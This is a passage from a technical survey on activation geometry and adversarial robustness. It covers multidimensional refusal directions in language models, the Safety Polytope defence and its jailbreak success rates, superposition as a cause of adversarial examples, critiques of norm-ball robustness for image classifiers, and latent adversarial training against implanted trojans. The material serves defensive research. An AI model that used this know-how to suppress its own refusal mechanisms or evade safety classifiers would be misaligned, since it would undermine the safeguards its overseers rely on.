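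Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all of them. Among 256 random directions from each cone, the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and they weakened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

These cones are a problem for the assumption that the angle between two directions measures how related their contents are. The basis vectors of a cone have a cosine of zero with each other, yet all of them control refusal. The direction in the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each basis vector. Two research groups could therefore correctly identify refusal directions in the same model that have a low cosine with each other.

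However, a single mechanism can produce a refusal cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever the inner product of its activation with w = (1, 1) exceeds some threshold. Moving the activation along (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two with non-negative weights makes refusal more likely. The model then has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one linear readout, and the same construction works in five dimensions.

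### Representational independence

To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular refusal directions affect each other. Within one layer they cannot, in the following sense. If r·v = 0 and v has length 1, removing the part of an activation x that lies along v gives

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the activation's component along a perpendicular direction, but later layers are nonlinear and process the changed activation, so they can change that component. One experiment tested this with two perpendicular refusal directions. The first was the usual one, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The experiment removed each direction in turn and measured the cosine between the other direction and the last token's activation on 128 harmful instructions. In later layers,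 removing either direction lowered the cosine for the other.

They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ),

where "without" means that the direction has been removed at that layer and all earlier ones. Because the condition covers many layers, it also detects indirect effects that build up through the network.

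The condition still depends on cosines, so it is sensitive to length. Removing the direction (0, 1) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The inner product with (1, 0) is still 3, but the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1. This matters less in a large model, where one direction usually accounts for little of an activation's length. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with a direction, removing that direction shortens the activation by only about 2%.

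Representational independence is also weaker than causal independence. In the ReLU example, removing b leaves a unchanged, so a test that measures only how strongly a is present could miss the interaction. The test would detect it only if the unit's output affected one of the two directions in a later layer.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were close to representationally independent of the usual direction and of each other. Each was weaker than the one before, but all affected refusal much more than random vectors did. Changing the input text could also weaken one of these directions in the model's activations, so inputs can reach that part of the space.

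In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions together had a steadily larger effect on refusal, with diminishing returns. Combining the usual directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. The evidence is suggestive, but a single readout such as (1, 1) would also lose more of its input when two components are removed than when one is. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

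### A safe region with flat sides

Another proposal starts from the region of safe activations instead of the directions that change behaviour. A linear probe uses a single direction and a threshold to divide the space in two. Suppose the activations (2, −3) and (−3, 2) are unsafe, but the point halfway between them, (−0.5, −0.5), is safe. No single direction and threshold can classify all three correctly, because if two points lie on the same side of a line, so does their midpoint. Two linear constraints can, for example that neither coordinate exceeds 1. The points that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets.

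Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, built a defence on this idea and named it SaP, for Safety Polytope. A small trained layer, the concept encoder, turns the activation h into a list of features f by a linear map followed by a ReLU. SaP treats f as safe if

φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where each vector φₖ and threshold ξₖ defines one facet. Training needs only labels for safe and unsafe texts. A safe example adds to the loss unless it satisfies every constraint by a margin, while an unsafe example has to violate only one, which an assignment rule picks, by the same margin.

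With this shape, the average of two safe feature vectors is always safe, but the average of two unsafe ones can be safe or unsafe. This is an assumption about how the encoder arranges its features, because the labels do not establish it in advance.

When an activation falls outside the polytope, SaP moves it to a nearby safe point before the model chooses its next token. It measures nearness by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and so assumes that changes with equal L1 norms are equally large. The L1 norm depends on the axes. For example, the vector (3, 4) has an L1 norm of 7, but rotating it to (5, 0) gives an L1 norm of 5. A rotation of the residual stream that leaves every output the same could therefore change which safe point is nearest.

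The table shows average attack success across nine methods and two classifiers' accuracy in separating safe from unsafe texts. Chen and colleagues kept one method for evaluation only and trained SaP on data from the three most effective of the rest for each model.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Attack success, SaP | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
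| Accuracy of the polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of a neural network of equal size | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. The neural network classified texts more accurately than the polytope on all three models, but steering with it gave a weaker defence. Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's stronger defence to its geometry. At the least, the comparison shows that a boundary can be good for detection without being good for steering activations.

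The results are weaker evidence that safe activations themselves form a polytope. Attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time on average without the concept encoder and 1.7% with it. On Qwen2, the encoder made no significant difference. For Ministral, at least, the polytope seems to exist in the encoder's features rather than in the activations it takes as input. SaP also made Ministral's answers incoherent under many attacks, so some of the drop in successful attacks may come from disrupting the model in general.

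The facets specialised to some extent, although training used no labels for types of harm. One responded most to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying. Adding facets improved the defence up to about 20 on Llama 2 and 30 on the other two models, but many facets were rarely active even in training.

### Fewer planes, or a cone around unsafe activations

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* how many facets are necessary and whether they should be flat. They trained separate constraints for each of 14 types of harm in BeaverTails, a dataset of texts labelled as safe or unsafe. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. With random starting directions on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25. With the sparse autoencoder, their procedure ended with two planes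 for 10 of the 14 types on that model and for 12 of 14 on Qwen3.5-9B, where one type had no result. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B was about 95 to 99%.

Uehara and colleagues see this as suggestive support for the linear representation hypothesis. But they chose the number of planes by clustering unsafe examples and maximising the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. This score is undefined for a single cluster, so they could hardly have ended up with one plane. Two planes were also not always enough. On Qwen2-1.5B, they classified texts about child abuse with 83% accuracy, while five planes with random starting directions reached 93%.

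They also tried a cone that encloses unsafe activations, unlike the cone of Wollschläger and colleagues, which contains directions that control refusal. A feature vector counts as unsafe if the line from the cone's tip to it makes an angle smaller than the opening angle α with the cone's axis. With the tip at (0, 0), the axis along (1, 0) and α = 45 degrees, (4, 3) is unsafe at 37 degrees and (3, 4) is safe at 53 degrees. At α = 90 degrees, the cone becomes a half-space bounded by a plane.

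In one test that combined all types of harm and used 36 constraints, the cone was 95.6% accurate and the polytope 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to constraint vectors of very different lengths, which the cone's formula rescales. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that the boundary is curved.

On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the cone and the polytope seem to perform about equally well when each type of harm is tested separately. When both started from the sparse autoencoder's directions, each was more accurate for five types, and they tied on two. Most of the learned angles were between 70 and 90 degrees, so most cones were nearly flat. The exceptions were child abuse and self-harm, at around 50 degrees.

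These experiments tested classification on texts from the same dataset and did not include attacks. Despite its high accuracy on labelled texts, the polytope added little practical protection on a separate set of 482 prompts. It raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2-1.5B blocked only from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of helpful requests allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Interference between overlapping concepts

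Exact readouts such as (1, −4/3) can exist for every concept only if there are no more concepts than dimensions. A network in superposition has more, so its concepts cannot all be separately readable by exact linear formulas. If each direction vⱼ has length 1 and aᵢ is the strength of concept i, the simplest readout of concept j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The sum is interference. Usually few concepts are active at once, and their contributions partly cancel. But suppose 1,000 other concepts each have strength 0.1 and a cosine of 0.016 or −0.016 with concept j. If the signs are random, the interference is typically around 0.05. If an attacker makes all the contributions positive, it is 1.6, more than a fully active concept with strength 1 would contribute.

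Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition helps explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to make mistakes. They trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer leads such a network to store more of them, which increases superposition. The networks became more vulnerable to attack as superposition rose.

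The one striking dip in vulnerability came when the networks arranged features in pairs that point in opposite directions. A cosine of −1 can do little harm in such a network, because an active feature pushes its opposite below zero and the ReLU at the output turns the negative value into zero. The arrangement fails only when both features are active, because they then cancel. Opposite directions can therefore limit interference, as perpendicular ones do.

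Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced superposition in the small networks. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not control superposition directly or measure it exactly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis would expect if those versions had less superposition. This evidence is indirect and does not show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable.

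Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict which changes to the input an attacker should make. Their simplest network computes h = Wx from the input x and scores class c by w_c·h. To favour class k over class j, the attacker has to increase (w_k − w_j)·h. Among input changes δ of a fixed L2 length, the most effective is

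δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In their trained networks, the column of W for an input pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector w of the class that the input supports. The attack therefore changes an input for a third class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_k − w_j). If all the class vectors were perpendicular, this product would be zero, and the attack would change only the inputs for classes j and k. With superposition, it also changes inputs that should be irrelevant.

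When feature directions overlap, a small input change can move a feature's readout further. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The most effective input change of a given length then moves one feature's readout √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same length to that feature alone.

In the experiments, each class had its own group of inputs, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. Stevinson and colleagues could therefore check whether an attack had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. The attacks found by a standard search had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attacks. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In this case perpendicular directions did bring causal independence,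 partly because the network had no nonlinear step like the one in the ReLU example.

Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their directions similarly. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

The evidence from more realistic networks is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classifier. They used the overlap between class vectors to predict how strongly an attack would push the input towards each uninvolved class, then compared these predictions with the measured effects. With a two-dimensional layer, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 59% of images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the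 correlation fell to 0.16. Interference between class vectors therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though overlap in earlier layers could still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

A linear probe for refusal or deception could have the same weakness, since text that slightly activates many unrelated concepts might shift its score. This extrapolates from small networks and image classifiers to language models.

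Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by leaving the network fewer features to store. In a similar small network with 30 strong input features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training at the two sparsest settings dropped none.

The design made this result likely. A weak feature could not exceed 0.2, while the attacks could change the input by a distance of about 1 at the sparsest setting and more at the others. An attack could completely overwrite any weak feature, so storing it would have been of little use. The size of the allowed perturbations partly determines which features adversarial training preserves.

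## Norm balls around inputs as a definition of robustness

Adversarial training needs a definition of the changes an attacker may make. For images, researchers have mostly used a norm ball around the original input. This assumes that equal distances represent equally large changes and that every point in the ball is worth defending. Images are a good place to test both assumptions because people can judge whether two pictures show the same thing, which they cannot do with two activations.

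### From adversarial examples to a norm ball

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, explains that attackers find these altered images, called adversarial examples, by using the gradient of the loss, as developers do in training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack adjusts the pixels to raise it.

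A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can change its label. Suppose it labels an image "cat" when the score w·x + b is positive, and an attacker may change each number in the image by at most ε. The most damaging change lowers number i by ε if wᵢ is positive and raises it by ε if wᵢ is negative. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by about 1.9. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves the score by about 0.03.

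For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks with a single step of this kind. Madry and colleagues (2017) used several smaller steps and moved the image back into the ball whenever a step had left it, a method known as projected gradient descent. They also gave adversarial training its standard form:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

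Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is an image, y is its label, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss. The attacker picks the δ in the ball that maximizes the loss, and training adjusts θ to lower that maximum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps for each training image in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, so a round of training takes about nine times as much compute as usual.

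A norm ball makes this problem manageable. Moving an image back into an L-infinity ball only requires clipping each number to within ε of its original value. The ball also makes proofs easier. For the linear classifier, the lowest score in the ball is exactly w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁, so if this score is positive, no attack within the ball can succeed. Deep networks usually require looser bounds, but a successful proof still covers every point in the ball, including attacks nobody has thought of.

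The ball also makes defences easy to compare. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly wherever an attacker moves them within the ball. Researchers usually estimate it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this estimate is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

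The standard ball for CIFAR-10 has an L-infinity radius of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by the full amount gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, compared with about 22.6 typically between two images of random noise. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0% in this ball.

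Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the limit on perturbation size is meant to ensure that a perturbation doesn't change what the image means. A ball can be too narrow, leaving out changes that people ignore, and also too wide, including changes that alter what people see.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

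If an image consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. People see the same stripes, but the L2 distance between the original and shifted images is √3072, or about 55.4. That is the largest possible distance between two images of this size, and 32 times what the standard ball allows.

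Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that even a slight rotation or shift of an image can produce a large Lp distance. Their attacks rotated images by up to 7.5 degrees, shifted them by up to 3.2 pixels or warped them locally. Networks they trained only against small changes in pixel values remained vulnerable to these spatial attacks, and networks trained only against spatial attacks remained vulnerable to small changes in pixel values.

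Jordan and colleagues also prove that combining both kinds of attack can produce images that neither can produce alone. In a flat area, such as a clear sky, warping does nothing because each pixel takes the value of an identical neighbour, but an attacker can still add a little noise. At a sharp edge, warping can turn a black pixel white, which noise of 8/255 cannot do. If an image has both kinds of area, an attacker can add noise to the flat area and warp the edge, and neither attack alone can produce the result.

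Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks within the standard L-infinity ball classified 49.0% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks but only 4.8% under attacks that warped the image slightly. It classified 54.5% correctly under attacks that shifted the colours, so some protection extended beyond the ball. But it classified only 1.0% of images correctly under all four kinds of attack tested.

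Enlarging the ball until it includes small shifts would not work. The striped image would need a radius of 1, but a radius of 0.5 is already too large. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. The balls around a cat image and a truck image would then both contain this grey image, and no classifier could label it correctly for both.

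Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that real attackers don't have to make their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car can visibly alter a traffic sign, because no person checks every image the car processes. Gilmer and colleagues called in 2018 for research based on more realistic attackers. Both are arguments against the norm ball as a description of what attackers do, but it may still be a useful test.

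### Label changes inside the ball

A classifier that answers "3" for every image has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, because no perturbation can change its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier like this as the extreme case of excessive invariance, a failure to respond to changes that matter.

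They also give a more realistic example with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in white on black. Suppose a classifier first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so perturbations smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the classifier. Dimming the stroke of a "1" from 1 to 0.6 and drawing the missing strokes of a "4" at 0.4 changes no pixel by more than 0.4. People would probably see a grey "4", but the classifier's first step turns the image back into exactly the original "1".

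To create such images automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues started with a test digit and searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. They altered the test digit to look as much like that training digit as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, added a larger radius and digits that one of them altered by hand.

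| Change to the digit | Share for which people saw a different digit |
|---|---|
| About 25 of 784 pixels, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The exact shares depend on how one counts divided votes. The text of the 2019 paper requires 70% agreement on the new digit and gives 48 and 14 out of 100 for the first two rows.

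These images undermine even a mathematical guarantee. One network came with a proof that it classified at least 87% of the test images correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, it gave the original label for 96 but agreed with people on only 63. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it was about the original labels, and people had changed their answers for many of these images while the network had hardly changed its own.

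It is less certain how much of this invariance comes from training for robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on the examples for which people had changed their answer. At a radius of 0.4, there were 37 such examples. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of them (about 19), and a robust network, Binary-ABS, agreed on 8% (about 3). But the result depends on which undefended network is used. On the examples with about 25 changed pixels, the undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less than two of the robust networks. The undefended network in the 2020 paper agreed 80% of the time, while the robust networks' scores were the same in both papers.

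Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks that differ only in their training radius, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger radii agreed less with people. Even those trained with radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these label-changing attacks than an undefended network. Choosing a smaller ball may therefore not solve the problem, because the invariance extends beyond the ball used in training.

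Test accuracy does not reveal whether a classifier ignores changes that alter the true label, because a dataset can contain features that predict the label well but do not define it. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps identify an "8", and small perturbations barely affect it. Tramèr and colleagues give a simplified example in which one feature, with values of ½ or −½, defines the true label. In the cleaned-up dataset, a second feature, with values of 1 or −1, almost always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is robust to perturbations of up to 0.99, although changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ reverses the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to be robust within large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

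Excessive invariance has causes other than training on norm balls. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report that one can change the content that determines the class of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard loss for classifiers.

One classifier can also be both too sensitive and too invariant. The 2019 paper uses points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's length but ignores ten of its coordinates. The classifier is right on nearly all random points. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still place it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere,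 shrink the coordinates the classifier uses, and lengthen the ignored ones to keep the point on that sphere. The classifier will then wrongly place it on the inner sphere. Tests that look only for changed answers would miss the first kind of error.

The MNIST results may not carry over to colour photographs, because the MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the 8/255 that is standard for photographs. There is some evidence from photographs, though. Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from an ImageNet photograph with an L2 change of 23.2, while an almost invisible change to the same photograph was larger, at 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues (2018) in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

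### Why the CIFAR-10 benchmark remains unsolved

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether changes within the standard norm ball can alter an image's correct label. They raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74% by training a network on 300 million synthetic images, then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool it. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% on AutoAttack's images, because about 10% no longer fit their original labels. In one case, people no longer saw a horse in an image labeled "horse".

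A network could reach a perfect score only by keeping the original label on images that it no longer fits, so a perfect score would be a bad sign. The estimate applies to images generated by attacking a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks, so the share of invalid images probably depends on the network under attack.

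They also trained networks of many sizes to predict how robustness would improve with more computing power. Their curve also levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern chips. The two 90% figures may agree partly by coincidence. Human performance is not an upper limit on robust accuracy, since the certified MNIST network kept the old label on many images that people relabeled. The prediction is also uncertain because it extends far beyond the observed results, and better training methods could change it.

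In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. They propose that networks classify far too many images as members of each class. To sample the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat", they adjusted random noise until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They then computed the effective number of dimensions, the measure used for Mistral's activations in the section on dominant directions. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for these images and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. If the "cat" images fill almost the whole space, any photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

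Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional samples had higher robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. But the sampling method may explain part of this result. The samples start as random noise, which spreads evenly in all directions, and a vulnerable network needs only tiny adjustments to that noise, so its samples stay almost as spread out. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

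Their simplified mathematical model also explains only part of the effect. It replaces the "cat" images with an ellipsoid, and the typical squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, still four times the radius of the standard ball.

The same method shows that cosines can be unreliable under attack. Salvatore and colleagues report that in CLIP, which compares images with captions by cosine, photographs typically score about 0.3 with a caption such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. They adjusted noise to produce images with cosines of at least 0.6, about twice the typical score for a photograph. These images are far outside any norm ball around a photograph, so measuring robust accuracy does not detect them.

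### Perceptual distances

If pixel distances match human vision poorly, researchers can look for a distance that matches it better and keep the rest of the min-max problem. Laidlaw and colleagues chose LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations of an image classifier. At each layer and each position in the image, the classifier computes a vector. LPIPS scales these vectors to length 1 and measures the L2 distance between the vectors for the two images. For such vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so in the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used,

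d(x, x′)² = Σ over layers of the average over positions of (2 − 2cos(g, g′)),

where g and g′ are the activations for the two images at the same layer and position. The new set of allowed changes is therefore a norm ball around an image's rescaled activations, and cosine similarities determine its shape.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human vision by showing people an image and an altered version, for one second each, and asking whether they were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS based on AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference, and did much better than plain L2 distance. But this correlation compares averages for groups of images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is as accurate for single images, where an attacker would exploit its errors.

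They then trained networks against the worst perturbation within an LPIPS ball. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that this perceptual training did not use. "Own" means the network's own activations defined the distance.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
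| L-infinity ball | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS ball, own | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| LPIPS ball, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training protects against a much broader range of attacks than training on an L-infinity ball, although it protects less against L-infinity attacks. Its advantage over training directly on the four attacks is smaller, especially for the version that keeps high accuracy on unaltered images. But it took a quarter of the time and did not require knowing the attacks in advance. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, it raised accuracy under five combined attacks to 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on an L2 ball. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the worst of all five attacks there because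 of the computation required.

The LPIPS ball gives a broader definition of robustness, but one that is also harder to satisfy. The networks remain weak against attacks within the ball. Under the strongest such attack, the best network's accuracy fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

Attackers can also fool the distance metric. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions. Everyone who judged a set had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. LPIPS with AlexNet matched the human judgement on 92% of the sets, and plain L2 distance on 80%. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer version, by at most about 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that the metric would rank it as farther away. This reversed 78% of the correct LPIPS rankings but only 24% of the correct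 L2 rankings. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the correct LPIPS rankings. They checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible, but did not run a new human study.

These attacks increase the LPIPS distance between images that look alike, so an LPIPS ball, like a pixel ball, can be too narrow. In principle, it could also be too wide. If two images of different classes have the same hidden activations, as in the 2018 experiments by Jacobsen and colleagues, a distance based only on those activations would be zero.

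Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed two images with the same label closer together than two images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label. A useful ball only has to avoid label changes close to each image, so the proof doesn't rule out finding a better distance than LPIPS without solving the whole vision task.

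### The ball as a test problem

Jacobsen and colleagues, whose work provides some of the strongest evidence against norm balls, still called robustness within them "a useful benchmark task" in 2019. The main advantage of norm balls is precision. A single counterexample within 8/255 of an image refutes the claim that a network is robust on that image within that radius. Researchers can dispute the choice of radius, but they can check whether an attack stayed within it. Tramèr and colleagues needed this precision for their own criticism, because it let them show that their altered digits lay inside a ball where the network had been proven robust.

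Norm-ball tests provide much stronger evidence that a network is flawed than that it is safe. A network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 clearly does not process images as people do, because most images in that ball look the same to people. A network with high robust accuracy might still fail under a small rotation or ignore a change that matters.

Training on norm balls also seems to bring networks somewhat closer to human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, who trained ImageNet classifiers on L2 balls with radii of 1, 3 and 10, then searched for changes of size up to 30 that altered these networks' answers. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The same changes often altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. Norm balls were therefore useful for training, but the experiment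 also supports the criticism that they poorly define what looks the same, because an L2 ball of radius 30 contains many changes that people notice.

Research on language models often lacks such a precise test. An attacker can rewrite a request completely, and someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Simko and colleagues used two automatic judges, which gave very different counts of successful attacks. With an image classifier and a fixed ball, the two counts would have to be the same.

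## Norm balls around hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) places the norm ball around a language model's hidden activations, which are continuous, because text is made of discrete tokens and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can. This carries over the assumptions behind norm balls around images, but people can't check those assumptions by looking at a perturbed activation as they can with a perturbed image.

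### How latent adversarial training works

LAT splits a network at some layer. Let f be the part up to that layer and g the rest, so that f(x) is the activation for input x and g(f(x)) is the output. Training solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where θ contains the weights of both parts and y is the desired output. The only difference from adversarial training on images is that δ changes the activation instead of the input. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

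1. Compute f(x).
2. Search for the most damaging δ by projected gradient descent, as for images. With an L2 ball, this means shrinking δ to length ε whenever a step has made it longer.
3. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss at f(x) + δ.

Suppose the rest of the network computes the score 2h₁ − h₂ and answers correctly when the score is positive. The activation (3, 4) has a score of 2. With ε = 1, the search ends at δ = (−0.89, 0.45), which lowers the score by √5 to about −0.24 and makes the answer wrong. Training then changes the weights until the score is positive at the perturbed point too. In 4,096 dimensions, a random δ of the same length would typically change such a score only 1/64 as much.

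*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) explains why latent adversarial training might help with failures that developers have not found. Some failures appear only on rare inputs. A trojan, or backdoor, is an extreme case, because the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger. Searching all possible inputs for the trigger is infeasible. But hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so it may be easier to set off the failure by perturbing hidden activations.

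Casper and colleagues use the ball in training to make the model robust to unforeseen inputs, and they do not assume that an attacker can change activations. Borji's objection that real attackers do not stay inside a norm ball is therefore weaker here than it is for images. LAT succeeds if training inside the ball prevents failures that ordinary inputs cause.

### Held-out attacks and trojans

To test this, Casper and colleagues implanted eight trojans in each of several networks and then continued training on clean data. They compared LAT with random perturbations of hidden activations and with adversarial training on the input, which for text meant the token embeddings. They ran each method with several values of ε and plotted ordinary performance against robustness. The Pareto frontier of such a plot is the set of results that no other result beats on both measures.

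LAT succeeded most clearly with ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, tested on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. It produced every point on the frontier and improved the area under the frontier 68% more than input-space training did. Its advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by an image patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features.

The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. For DeBERTa-v3-large, which classified whether a text described someone being injured, LAT's advantage was about 1%. For Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same trojans better than input-space training when the clean data came from one dataset and worse when it came from another. Each of the three methods made the trojans stronger in some runs.

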